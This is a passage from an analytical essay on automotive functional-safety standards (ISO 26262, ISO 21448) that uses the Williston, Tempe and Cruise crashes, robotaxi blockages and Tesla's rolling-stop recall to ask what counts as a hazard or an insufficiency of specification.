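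Here "event" means a hazardous event, and the vertical bar means "given". This corrects the arithmetic, but the inequality holds only if engineers have identified every combination that can lead to the harm, and the sum omits scenarios in Area 3.

ISO's 2019 document also works out a test for emergency braking. The test aims to ensure that false braking does not expose drivers to more rear-end collisions than they already accept in cars without the system. The hazardous scenario is braking for more than 340 milliseconds when an attentive driver would see no need for it. This excludes a car that correctly stops for a child and is hit from behind. The calculation includes accidents after justified braking only as a reason for adding a safety margin.

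### A highway chauffeur

Becker and colleagues applied the 2019 method to a generic Level 3 "highway chauffeur" for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. They studied how the system keeps a car in its lane and changes lanes, and identified four hazards at the level of the vehicle:

- The car leaves its lane or the road.
- It changes into a lane where something is in the way.
- It stops partway through a lane change, between two lanes.
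- The system interferes with another safety system that should take priority.

From these they derived five safety goals. They found 59 possible triggering events related to sensors, algorithms and other system limits, and 22 related to foreseeable misuse, and proposed 126 measures in response. Part of the analysis used STPA, Leveson's method.

Becker and colleagues used the categories in a US database of fatal crashes to look for difficult conditions. One category is drivers who swerve. A system that follows the car in front when it cannot detect the lane markings may swerve if that car swerves, so they suggest checking the other car's path against nearby landmarks. A camera may also fail to detect crosswinds and black ice, so the car could compare its planned path with the path it actually takes.

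*Approach for Deriving Scenarios for Safety of the Intended Functionality*, a companion paper by Rau, Becker and Brewer, shows how several ordinary conditions can combine. For example, snow covers the lane markings, so the car has to rely on other landmarks such as guard rails. The snow also sticks to the radar, which then cannot detect the rails, and the car drifts into the next lane.

Becker and colleagues did no simulation or road testing, so their counts don't show how often a real chauffeur would meet these conditions or whether the 126 measures would work. The totals also depend on how finely the analysts divided the cases. The study does show how much more detail the method requires than HARA at the same stage. An item definition under ISO 26262 can leave the choice of technology open, but engineers cannot analyse a camera's limits until they know the system will have one. Choosing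 a particular camera model later may introduce new limits and force them to repeat part of the analysis.

### What the standard excludes

ISO 21448 leaves attacks on a vehicle's computers to the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434. It also excludes hazards that come directly from the technology. For example, a lidar measures distances with laser light, and its beam could damage someone's eyes while the sensor works normally. ISO refers that danger to the standards for lasers. Like ISO 26262, ISO 21448 excludes fire, electric shock and toxic substances, but it covers them when the intended functionality directly causes them.

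ISO 21448 also excludes deliberate abuse. ISO's 2021 draft gave the example of a driver who uses a substitute hand to fool a system that checks for hands on the steering wheel. To be excluded under the published wording, the driver's action must be deliberate and "clearly violate" the intended use. In ISO's 2019 example of a lane-keeping function, test drives showed that only someone who intentionally altered the steering wheel could deceive the sensor. ISO classed this as abuse and accepted the remaining risk.

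The distinction between misuse and abuse depends on the driver's intention, which a car can't easily detect. A driver who falls asleep and misses a request to take over has misused the system, and the developers have to plan for that. The experts Becker and colleagues interviewed considered it abuse to ignore the same request deliberately. In both cases, the car gets no response and the danger to other people on the road is the same.

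## What do automated driving crashes without component faults show?

Automated cars have killed and injured people in crashes where investigators found no broken part. In most of these crashes, the car did something its designers would not have wanted, and ISO 21448 covers such crashes better than ISO 26262 does. Few are clear cases of harm from a system that worked as intended. The closest are incidents in which a robotaxi stopped, as its designers intended, and got in the way of emergency crews.

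Investigators were trying to explain the crashes, not classify them under these standards, and ISO had not yet published ISO 21448 when the first two happened. The companies' specifications are also not public. Any classification is therefore partly a judgment about what the designers wanted.

### Williston, Florida, 2016

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was travelling on a divided highway near Williston with Autopilot on. Autopilot was a Level 2 system, so the driver still had to watch the road. A lorry coming the other way turned left across the car's path.

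The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents in the United States but does not assign blame. According to its report *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the Tesla driver's last action was to set the cruising speed to 74 mph (119 km/h), 9 mph above the limit, nearly two minutes before the crash. The road was straight and dry, and the Tesla and truck drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see and avoid each other. Neither the Tesla driver nor the car braked. The car hit the side of the truck's trailer at 74 mph and passed underneath, which sheared off the car's roof and killed the Tesla driver.

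Investigators found no mechanical problem that would have affected the handling or braking of either vehicle. Automatic emergency braking was on, but the car's data contain no sign that it detected the lorry. *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), a report by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, explains that the car braked for an obstacle only if its camera and radar agreed. The camera's software relied on a large set of images of the backs of vehicles, and engineers had designed the radar to detect vehicles travelling in the same direction as the car, so neither was suited to detecting the side of a turning lorry.

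This limitation was normal at the time. NHTSA asked a dozen car makers and several suppliers, and none said that its systems up to the 2016 model year were meant to brake for crossing traffic. Such braking had proved unreliable in earlier tests, and trying to improve it risked making cars brake for no reason.

The two agencies reached different conclusions because they asked different questions. NTSB looked for the cause of the crash, and named the lorry driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation. It also said that Autopilot's design had contributed. The system was active for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip and detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds in total. Tesla's manual limited the steering function to highways and roads with limited access, but the software allowed it on this road, which had side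 turnings and driveways, at speeds of up to 90 mph.

NHTSA's investigation did not identify a defect or any incident in which the systems "did not perform as designed". The agency accepted that Tesla had considered distracted drivers and had dealt with the risk. It also calculated that the rate of crashes in which airbags deployed fell by almost 40% after Tesla installed the steering function, though this figure covers all driving, not just driving with Autopilot on. NHTSA added that closing the investigation was not a finding that no defect existed.

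Under ISO 26262, the failure to brake was not a hazard on either reading of "design intent", because the designers neither specified braking for crossing traffic nor expected it. ISO 21448 covers the crash. The inability to recognize the side of a lorry was a performance insufficiency, the crossing lorry was the triggering condition, and continuing at 74 mph was the hazardous behaviour. The weak check on the driver's attention was a further insufficiency, since the standard expects designers to plan for foreseeable misuse. Under IEC 61508, fast traffic is a hazard whatever the electronics do. Whether a safety function also failed depends on whether leaving crossing traffic out of the specification was a mistake.

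### Tempe, Arizona, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into an automated test vehicle hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. There was no pedestrian crossing at that point. The vehicle's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. The final report by NTSB gives the sequence:

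| Seconds before impact | Speed | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 mph | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 mph | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 mph | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Stationary |
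| 2.5 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 mph | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The software used an object's class and previous positions to predict its path. It generally assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded its previous positions, so it kept losing the evidence that the woman was moving across the road.

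It is less clear what the designers assumed about people who cross away from a crossing. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report from the same investigation, says that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". But it also says that the software could predict such a person's path from their observed speed, as long as it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. The final report confirms this for people crossing in the middle of a block. The design therefore made some provision for them, but it worked only after the software had recognized a pedestrian.

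In an emergency, the software held back from braking for one second after it identified a collision course, a delay Uber called "action suppression". Uber defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 m/s² or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³. During that second, the software checked the danger and looked for another path. The human operator could also take over, but the software gave no alarm to prompt this. Uber had added the delay because it feared that false detections of danger would cause violent manoeuvres. If braking within the 7 m/s² and 5 m/s³ limits could no longer prevent the collision after the delay, the software only sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

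The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph. A rough calculation shows how much the delay mattered. When the delay began, the car was moving at 19.3 metres per second and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. If it had braked at the full 7 m/s² from that moment, its speed at impact would have been

√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 m/s

or about 18 mph. However, the limit on changes in braking meant that the car needed more than a second to reach full braking. Within that limit it would still have hit her at more than 30 mph. Removing the delay alone would thus have made only a modest difference, and the software lost far more time by failing to predict her path. Uber later ran the sensor data through a newer version, which kept an object's previous positions when its class changed. In that simulation the car began to brake more than four seconds before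 the original time of impact.

The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. Uber's system had disabled Volvo's own emergency braking, partly to avoid interference between the two sets of radars. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The operator was streaming a television programme on a phone and looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB's list of contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators, the woman's crossing while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

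The designers surely did not want the software to miss a woman crossing the road, so under ISO 26262 this was malfunctioning behaviour on the wider reading of "design intent". On the narrower reading it was not, because the software followed its rules. The delay and the weak braking were intended on either reading, so they were not malfunctioning behaviour. Under ISO 21448, the unstable classification was a performance insufficiency, and the rule that discarded previous positions was an insufficiency of specification. The delay is harder to classify because Uber chose it to avoid another danger and relied on an attentive operator to make up for it. The NTSB concluded that ruling out hard braking when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk, which suggests that this part of the trade-off was bad.

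Uber's fleet had 37 other crashes and incidents in automated mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 25 of them, another vehicle rear-ended the test vehicle. Some of these may have resembled the case in which a car correctly brakes for a child and the driver behind hits it. The totals do not show why the test vehicles had slowed or stopped, or whether they needed to.

### San Francisco, October 2023

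On the night of 2 October 2023, a woman in San Francisco was crossing a four-lane street against the signal when oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human-driven Nissan hit her and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi also hit her, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, pieced together the timing from two reports that Cruise had commissioned:

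| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Speed of the robotaxi | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 mph | The woman steps onto the crossing |
| −5.3 | 13.5 mph | She leaves the robotaxi's lane |
| −2.9 | 17.6 mph | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | 18.4 mph | She enters the robotaxi's lane, about 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) ahead |
| −0.25 | 19.1 mph | The software sends steering and braking commands |
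| 0 | 18.6 mph | The robotaxi hits her |
| 1.78 | 0 mph | It stops |
| 1.83 | Rising to 7.7 mph | It starts to pull over and drags her about 20 feet (6 metres) |
| 8.8 | 0 mph | It comes to its final stop |

Cruise itself commissioned both reports, hiring the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its response and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients included General Motors as well as Cruise. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

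Even so, Exponent found that the robotaxi could have avoided hitting the woman if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. Earlier, when she first walked across that lane, the robotaxi had sped up by about 8 mph because a machine-learning model predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. Koopman considers speeding up inconsistent with California's traffic rules, which require drivers to take care around people on a crossing.

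The dragging was a separate problem. Cruise had programmed its cars to leave the traffic lane after some collisions and reach a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop meant to reduce the risk of another crash. Exponent found three errors behind the decision to pull over, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The software did not detect where the woman was, misidentified the part of the car that had hit her, and had the car's location wrong. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout. The robotaxi might have continued for up to 100 feet, but it stopped early because the software detected a wheel slipping.

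Exponent identified no hardware or software failure, which Koopman takes as evidence that engineers need to look for functional insufficiencies as well as faults. Five weeks after the crash, however, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles for what NHTSA's *Automated Driving System* (2025) calls a software defect. Cruise said the updated software would have kept the car where it was. Exponent's finding and NHTSA's description are compatible if "failure" means a departure from the specification and "defect" means a dangerous design. Exponent also said that a mapping error contributed to the pull-over. If the stored map was wrong, Avizienis and colleagues would call that a fault, so the crash may have involved a fault.

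ISO 21448 clearly covers the dragging, because the software could not recognize that someone was under the car. The triggering condition was a person low on the ground in the car's path. Whether ISO 26262 also covers it depends on the design intent. Moving off with a woman underneath was malfunctioning behaviour if the robotaxi was intended to pull over only when this was safe, but not if the written definition said "pull over when the system detects a side impact".

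### Robotaxis that block emergency crews

People had repeatedly criticized Cruise for robotaxis that stopped and blocked the street. Koopman thinks this criticism may have encouraged a design in which the cars pulled over after a collision without waiting for remote staff.

San Francisco's count of cases in which robotaxis interfered with emergency crews rose from at least 55 to 74. Koopman and Widen say nobody has definitively shown that any of these cases injured a person. They probably mean the delays, because they include a collision with a fire engine among the 74 and elsewhere describe a collision with a fire engine that injured a robotaxi passenger.

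These delays differ from the three crashes because the car stops as a safety measure, and stopping can harm others. If it blocks a fire engine, somebody several streets away may wait longer for help. Harm from that wait is hard to prove, since investigators would have to show that the patient or the building would have fared better if help had arrived a few minutes earlier. The lack of proven injuries is therefore weak evidence that the delays did no harm.

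Stops that would be harmless individually can also be serious when many cars stop together. In one mass stranding, many robotaxis stopped after a nearby concert had apparently overloaded the mobile phone network. Koopman and Widen ask what would happen if an earthquake cut off communications or the power supply to traffic lights. Engineers who analyse a single car could reasonably judge a stop in the road to be minor, and miss the effect of dozens of cars stopping at once for the same reason.

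If the designers wanted the car to stop in such situations, there is no malfunctioning behaviour and no hazard under ISO 26262. Under ISO 21448, it isn't obvious that standing still counts as hazardous behaviour. If it does, engineers could add a rule to the specification, such as Koopman and Widen's suggestion that robotaxis leave the traffic lanes whenever a fire engine with its siren on is nearby. But such a rule would sometimes require a car to move when its software cannot identify what is around it, and the woman in San Francisco was dragged because a car did that.

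### Safety defects in US law

US law can treat a vehicle as defective even if every part works. NHTSA can act against a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. According to Koopman and Widen, it looks for a behaviour, design flaw or other problem it can link to a pattern of losses. Driver misuse doesn't necessarily excuse the manufacturer. In the Williston investigation, NHTSA cited a 1975 court decision under which an unreasonable risk from foreseeable abuse by owners may be a defect.

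NHTSA later applied this idea to Autopilot. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) reports an analysis of 956 crashes. Investigators set aside 489 because, for example, they had too little data, the other vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not in use. The other 467 fell into three groups:

| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver had time to react to | 211 |
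| The car left the road on a slippery surface | 145 |
| The car left the road after the driver switched off the automatic steering by accident | 111 |

Foreseeable misuse of Tesla's Autopilot apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did a great deal of the driving but did too little to keep drivers attentive. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million vehicles because the system's controls might not prevent misuse. When NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, it opened another to check whether the remedy worked.

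NTSB had named much the same weakness as a contributing factor at Williston, where NHTSA had found no defect. The weakness had become easier to demonstrate because hundreds of crashes now shared a pattern. The figures include no mileage, so they don't show whether Autopilot is more dangerous than ordinary driving, but NHTSA did not need to show that. Koopman and Widen note that NHTSA has not historically based its decisions on whether a vehicle reduces risk overall, so a system that prevents more crashes than it causes can still have a safety defect.

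The legal idea is therefore broader than a hazard in ISO 26262. It also covered a system that was recalled for rolling slowly through stop signs, although its makers had programmed it to do so. In principle, it could extend to a pattern of rear-end collisions after correct braking, if NHTSA judged the risk unreasonable. Its drawback for designers is that a pattern of losses appears only after crashes have happened. The Autopilot recall, for example, came more than seven years after the Williston crash.

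### The cases under the three definitions

In the table, "depends" means that the classification changes with how one reads the specification or the design intent. The IEC 61508 column uses Fowler's view that traffic is the equipment under control, so every case involves a hazard, and the open question is whether a safety function also failed.

| Case | IEC 61508 | ISO 26262 | ISO 21448 |
|---|---|---|---|
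| Williston: the car does not brake for a crossing lorry | Hazard. Failure depends on whether the specification should have included crossing traffic | No hazard: nobody intended the car to brake for crossing traffic | Hazard: the sensing was limited and the check on the driver was weak |
| Tempe: the software does not predict that a woman is crossing | Hazard, and a systematic failure because the rules for predicting paths were mistaken | Depends: a hazard only if intent means what the designers wanted | Hazard: both the classification and the specification were insufficient |
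| Tempe: the software delays and limits braking | Hazard. Failure depends on whether the limits were a mistake | No hazard: the designers chose the limits | Depends on whether the limits were a mistake or a reasonable trade-off |
| San Francisco: the robotaxi drags a woman | Hazard, and a systematic failure if the rule for pulling over was mistaken | Depends: a hazard only if intent means more than the written rule | Hazard: the software could not detect a person under the car |
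| San Francisco: robotaxis stop and block emergency crews | Hazard, if harm includes the effects of delayed help. Failure depends on whether the specification should have covered emergency vehicles | No hazard if the designers wanted the cars to stop | Depends on whether the specification was incomplete and whether standing still is hazardous behaviour |
| Autopilot recall: drivers stop paying attention | Hazard. Failure depends on what the warnings had to achieve | Depends: the warnings worked as written but did not keep drivers attentive | Hazard: the system did not prevent foreseeable misuse |

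## Does functional insufficiency cover a function that was specified correctly and still does harm?

The text of ISO 21448 supports two readings of what makes a specification insufficient, and they differ on whether a function that was specified correctly and still does harm is covered. On the wide reading, a specification is insufficient if it contributes to hazardous behaviour, whatever its writers knew or wanted. On the narrow reading, it is insufficient only if it misses or gets wrong something it should have covered. For example, Uber's limits on hard braking are an insufficiency on the wide reading if they contributed to hazardous behaviour at Tempe, but on the narrow reading only if they were a mistake.

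### Support for each reading

ISO (2022) calls the specification "possibly incomplete" in its definition of an insufficiency of specification. The word "possibly" favours the wide reading, because it implies that a complete specification can also be insufficient. A note adds that functional insufficiencies lead to hazardous behaviour "by definition". ISO kept this note from the 2021 draft and expanded it slightly in the published edition. If a specification is insufficient because of what it leads to, nobody has to find a mistake in it to call it insufficient. An injury is usually good evidence that a car behaved hazardously, so harm would then prove that the specification was insufficient, and no specification that led to harm could count as correct.

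The examples in the standard suggest that functional insufficiency does not cover a correctly specified function, because they involve specifications that leave something out. One is an incomplete specification of the following distance, and another is a specification that omits a road sign. In the 2021 draft, the following-distance example said only that an insufficiency of specification could lead to an unsafe following distance. ISO then reworded it to say explicitly that the specification is incomplete.

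ISO's remark that functional insufficiencies could count as systematic faults also fits the narrow reading better, because systematic faults come from mistakes. It is weak evidence, though, since ISO then keeps the two separate.

Published descriptions of the standard lean towards the narrow reading. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) trace insufficiencies of specification to an "incomplete or faulty" specification in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*, and Koopman and Widen summarize them as incomplete requirements. Salem, Nolte and colleagues (2024) come closer to the wide reading in *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving*. They write that specifying a car's behaviour always involves assumptions and trade-offs, and that insufficiencies can result from either. Engineers choose trade-offs,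 so on this account they can create an insufficiency knowingly.

The definition better supports the wide reading, and it should count for more than its examples. But the wide reading depends on knowing what hazardous behaviour is.

### The circular definition

Neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262 defines hazardous behaviour, and Putze and colleagues found that this makes the other definitions circular. In the diagrams in ISO 21448, functional insufficiencies cause hazardous behaviour under triggering conditions, and this behaviour can lead to a hazard. But ISO defines functional insufficiencies, triggering conditions and hazards by their connection to hazardous behaviour.

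When the car brakes hard for a child and is hit from behind, its specification is insufficient if hard braking was hazardous behaviour. But if the diagrams serve as the definition, hard braking was hazardous behaviour only if it came from an insufficiency. An engineer could therefore decide that the specification was insufficient and the braking hazardous, or that neither was true, without contradicting the standard. Putze and colleagues conclude that ISO 21448 does not clearly define even its own objective, the safety of the intended functionality.

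The problem arose when ISO adapted ISO 26262's definition of hazard. It replaced "malfunctioning" with "hazardous" and "of the item" with "at the vehicle level", and deleted the note that gave the general meaning of hazard.

Putze and colleagues repair the definitions by returning to Guide 51's broad hazard. Each term then builds on the one before:

- Harm is physical injury or damage to people's health.
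- A hazard is a potential source of harm.
- Hazardous behaviour is behaviour of the function that can lead to a hazard.
- Triggering conditions and functional insufficiencies contribute to hazardous behaviour, as ISO already has it.

The repair removes the circularity and makes the wide reading more natural. Hard braking in front of another car can lead to a potential source of harm, so a specification that requires it contributes to hazardous behaviour. But so does a specification that lets a car drive past a school at 30 mph. Almost any specification for a moving car would be insufficient in this sense, so engineers could no longer use the term to tell good specifications from bad ones. They would have to judge whether the risk is unreasonable, much as they do under Guide 51.

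Developers can also avoid the circle by deciding what counts as hazardous. ISO says that an acceptance criterion may consist of physical parameters that define when a behaviour is hazardous. For example, if a lane-keeping function steers when it shouldn't, the developers might compare the disturbance with a gust of side wind, which drivers can handle. But if a team defines hazardous braking as braking without need, its definition excludes the collision that follows when a car brakes correctly for a child.

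### Finding an insufficiency before release

The wide reading does little to help an engineer find insufficiencies before a car is released, because harm can prove an insufficiency only after someone is hurt. An unproven insufficiency is only "potential", a label that could apply to almost any specification.

The narrow reading gives the engineer a clearer task, which is to compare the specification with what it should have covered. With a complete list of road signs, an engineer can easily find a sign missing from the specification. Most driving behaviour has no such list, so somebody has to decide what people want from the car before anyone can say what the specification lacks. In Zave and Jackson's framework, what people want is the requirement, R.

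Salem and colleagues point out that ISO 21448 requires developers to find insufficiencies in the specified behaviour but doesn't explain how. Their example is an automated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The car should obviously stop for someone who wants to cross, but it is less obvious what it should do if the person steps out beside the marked area. The developers may reasonably assume that an adult will wait for the car to pass, but a child might believe that cars have to stop there too. Passengers might also prefer the car to stop only when a collision is imminent, while pedestrians might expect it to slow down early.

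The proposed method makes such choices explicit. The developers first collect sources of people's expectations, such as traffic law. They then describe the road, the people and the vehicles in an ontology, a formal vocabulary that a computer can process. They also write rules that determine which manoeuvres are open to the car. Finally, logic software checks the descriptions and rules for contradictions.

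Salem and colleagues applied the method to two scenarios under German law and concluded that written assumptions help developers find and address insufficiencies. The test was small, and they were evaluating their own method. The software can detect a conflict between two rules, but not a false belief about children that both rules rest on. The list of assumptions is probably more useful than the logic, because a reviewer can ask what would happen if each assumption were false before anyone is hurt. The list would also include deliberate trade-offs, but the method does not establish whether the risk from them is reasonable, a question Salem and colleagues leave outside the article.

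### Tesla's rolling stops

In October 2020, Tesla released driver-assistance software that let some cars roll through all-way stops (junctions where every road has a stop sign). Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* to NHTSA (2022) lists seven conditions for this. The driver had to have enabled the function, the junction had to be an all-way stop, and the car had to be travelling below 5.6 mph (9 km/h). The system had to have detected no relevant moving cars nearby, and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists. Visibility had to be sufficient, and every road into the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. If any condition was not met, the car stopped completely.

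Tesla recalled 53,822 cars in January 2022 and disabled the function with a wireless software update. In the recall form's space for the cause of the defect, Tesla described how the function was designed to work. It estimated that 100% of the cars had the defect. It said that entering the junction without a full stop might increase the risk of a collision, but that it knew of no crashes or injuries.

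Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality* describes the recall as proactive. According to the recall report's chronology, Tesla met NHTSA about the function on 10 and 19 January and decided on the recall on 20 January. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that "there were no safety issues" (Insurance Journal, 2022). NHTSA replied that the law against selling vehicles with unsafe defects also covers "intentional design choices that are unsafe".

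The designers intended the car to roll, so this was not malfunctioning behaviour under ISO 26262. On the wide reading of ISO 21448, the specification was insufficient if it contributed to hazardous behaviour. It could do so if the system missed a cyclist, because the function's condition was that the system had detected no relevant cyclist. At 5.6 mph a car covers 2.5 metres a second, and a full stop would give the cameras more time to detect the cyclist.

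But no known injury had shown that the function was insufficient. The lack of known crashes was weak evidence that it was safe, because few cars had used it for long. Insurance Journal reported that the number of US cars with the software had grown from a few thousand at the end of September 2021 to nearly 60,000 by late January, and that drivers had to choose an "Assertive" mode to get rolling stops. An engineer using the wide reading could therefore have said only that the function was potentially insufficient.

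On the narrow reading, it is hard to say what the specification missed. Tesla had considered other cars, pedestrians, cyclists, visibility and speed. Someone could argue that the specification should also have included the legal duty to stop, since the function appeared to violate state traffic laws. The scope clause of ISO's 2021 draft covered driving laws only where breaking them could lead to safety hazards, and excluded legal compliance as such. The published scope clause omits this passage. Under the draft's approach, breaking the law would matter only if rolling through the junction was dangerous, which is the point in dispute.

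Koopman and Widen suppose a study showed that rolling stops reduce rear-end collisions and improve safety overall. They think people would probably still consider a car that automatically breaks traffic law an unreasonable risk. The company could also be liable for negligence if such a car hit a pedestrian it had not detected.

A year after the first recall, Tesla recalled 362,758 cars with the same driver-assistance software. Fortune (2023) reported that NHTSA's examples of unsafe behaviour around intersections again included not coming to a complete stop, but the article described this as the system misbehaving. If the designers now wanted the car to stop, the same movement had changed from intended behaviour to a departure from intent, even though it would have looked the same to a pedestrian at the junction.

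### Fewer deaths, but more pedestrians among them

Koopman and Widen also imagine an automated driving system that halves total road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians killed. Suppose, to add some figures, that 1,000 people a year die on the roads before its introduction and 200 of them are pedestrians:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 200 | 400 |
| Everyone else | 800 | 100 |
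| Total | 1,000 | 500 |

Pedestrians' share of deaths rises from 20% to 80%. The share quadruples whatever the starting figures are, and it can't exceed 100%, so the case is possible only if pedestrians make up at most a quarter of deaths at the start.

The system easily meets an acceptance criterion that requires it to be at least as safe overall as existing cars. However, Putze and colleagues quote another condition from ISO 21448, which requires that no known scenario could lead to an unreasonable risk for "specific road users". Pedestrians seem to fit that description. The condition would be easiest to apply if the extra deaths came from one scenario, such as people crossing in the rain. If the system were slightly worse for pedestrians in thousands of scenarios, each increase in risk might look reasonable by itself.

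Now suppose the designers knowingly caused the increase by making the car brake later for pedestrians, because this prevents many more deaths in rear-end collisions. On the wide reading, the specification is insufficient because it contributes to cars hitting pedestrians, and someone has to judge whether the risk to pedestrians is unreasonable. On the narrow reading, the specification is sufficient because the designers considered pedestrians and missed nothing. ISO 21448 deals only with hazards that result from functional insufficiencies, so nobody then has to answer the question about specific road users.

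A defender of the narrow reading could reply that the specification *did* miss something, because society does not want pedestrians harmed for the sake of other people's safety. That reply brings the narrow reading close to the wide one, and it relies on a standard of correctness outside the specification, which ISO's definitions don't provide. Putze and colleagues note that society's demands, the engineers' intention and the specification can all differ.

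### Harm that stays outside on either reading

Three limits apply however widely one reads "insufficiency". As in ISO 26262, only harm to people counts. The hazard must come from hazardous behaviour at the level of the vehicle. And the standard aims to remove only unreasonable risk. Several kinds of harm from correct performance therefore remain outside:

| Harm | Example | Limit that excludes it |
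|---|---|---|
| Damage to property, animals or the environment | A car brakes correctly, and the collision from behind wrecks both cars but injures nobody | Only harm to people counts |
| Injury from a risk that society accepts | Correct braking saves a child but injures a passenger's neck | Only unreasonable risk counts |
| Injury that no vehicle's behaviour causes | Robotaxis attract passengers away from safer public transport | The hazard must come from a vehicle's behaviour |
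| Unfair treatment | Companies test immature cars mostly in poor districts | Only injury or damage to health counts |

In Koopman and Widen's public transport example, harm could increase even if every robotaxi drove well. A passenger who switched from a train or bus to a robotaxi as safe as a human driver would face a higher risk, because driving is far more dangerous than mass transit. The loss of fares could also weaken transit services and move still more people onto the roads.

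Koopman and Widen also report that 11 of the 74 robotaxi incidents that San Francisco's fire department recorded were in or near the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. They acknowledge that the Tenderloin is also one of the busiest areas in the country for emergency crews, so the cars may not have performed worse there. The incidents still show how a burden can fall on one community without any single incident being severe.

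Mass strandings of robotaxis are a borderline case, because each car's stop is behaviour at the vehicle level but the danger may come from the number of cars that stop.

### Safety as a set of constraints

Koopman and Widen propose to define safety as meeting a set of constraints, of which low enough risk is only one. A safety constraint is a limit that stakeholders' requirements place on risk or on other aspects of the system. Stakeholders include people whom the system might harm, as well as its makers and users. Koopman and Widen replace harm with a broader idea of loss and change the definition of risk to match:

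| | ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 | Koopman and Widen |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a bad outcome | Harm: physical injury or damage to people's health | Loss: any adverse outcome, including injury to people or animals, damage to property, the environment or the system itself, and "negative societal externalities" |
| Risk | The probability of harm combined with its severity | The probability of a loss, or a pattern of losses, combined with the importance of the consequences to stakeholders |
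| What the system has to achieve | Absence of unreasonable risk | All safety constraints, as shown by a safety case |

These definitions count a loss regardless of who is to blame, so the passenger's neck injury counts even if the driver behind was following too closely. The word "pattern" covers cases such as the Tenderloin, where individual incidents are minor but their distribution matters. Replacing severity with importance to stakeholders lets some consequences be decisive however unlikely they are.

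In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), Koopman and Widen list criteria that an automated vehicle should meet all at once, including a lower overall risk than human driving in comparable conditions, no negligent driving, and measures against shifting risk onto vulnerable groups. The imagined system that kills more pedestrians would meet the overall-risk criterion but probably fail the one on shifting risk. Likewise, a rule that cars must obey stop signs would have excluded Tesla's function before its release, without an estimate of how many collisions it might cause.

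Koopman and Widen acknowledge that the constraints they propose can reduce a system's benefits and possibly even its overall safety. If rolling stops did prevent rear-end collisions, a ban on rolling stops would let some of those collisions happen. Someone who cares only about the total number of injuries would reject the constraint.

Koopman (2025) defends the higher standard in the slides *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*. Koopman compares the absence of unreasonable risk to food that is merely non-toxic, when people want food that is edible. In Koopman's view, the car industry's definition amounts to a car that is "not dangerous enough to be recalled".

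### Objections to the proposal

Nolte and colleagues also want to look beyond physical injury, but they think Koopman and Widen changed the wrong term. They argue that existing definitions of risk are already broad enough. ISO 31000, a general standard on risk management, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and the objectives could be anything. They also object that the new idea of loss mixes harm with its effects. If a robotaxi violates something people value, the violation is the harm, and a public backlash against robotaxis is a consequence of it. They would keep the word "harm" and extend it to violations of stakeholders' values, such as physical wellbeing, mobility and legality. This is tidier, but developers would still have the difficult task of finding out what everyone values.

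That task has no obvious end, because "negative societal externalities" could include traffic jams, lost jobs or the decline of a bus route. Koopman and Widen accept that designers can't assess every such risk before release, partly because some requirements will depend on future court decisions. They propose turning the most important concerns into rules for the car's behaviour. One such rule, which an engineer can program and test without modelling the whole city, would keep robotaxis off a road where another robotaxi has just got stuck.

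Broad duties that nobody ranks can prohibit a system altogether. Nolte and colleagues quote a German regulation that forbids autonomous vehicles to impair the safety or flow of traffic or to endanger anyone's life. They say that, taken literally, this would ban such vehicles, since some risk always remains and a car sometimes has to hold up traffic to be safe. Koopman and Widen's definitions avoid this flaw because they require only acceptable safety, but a careless list of constraints could have the same flaw.

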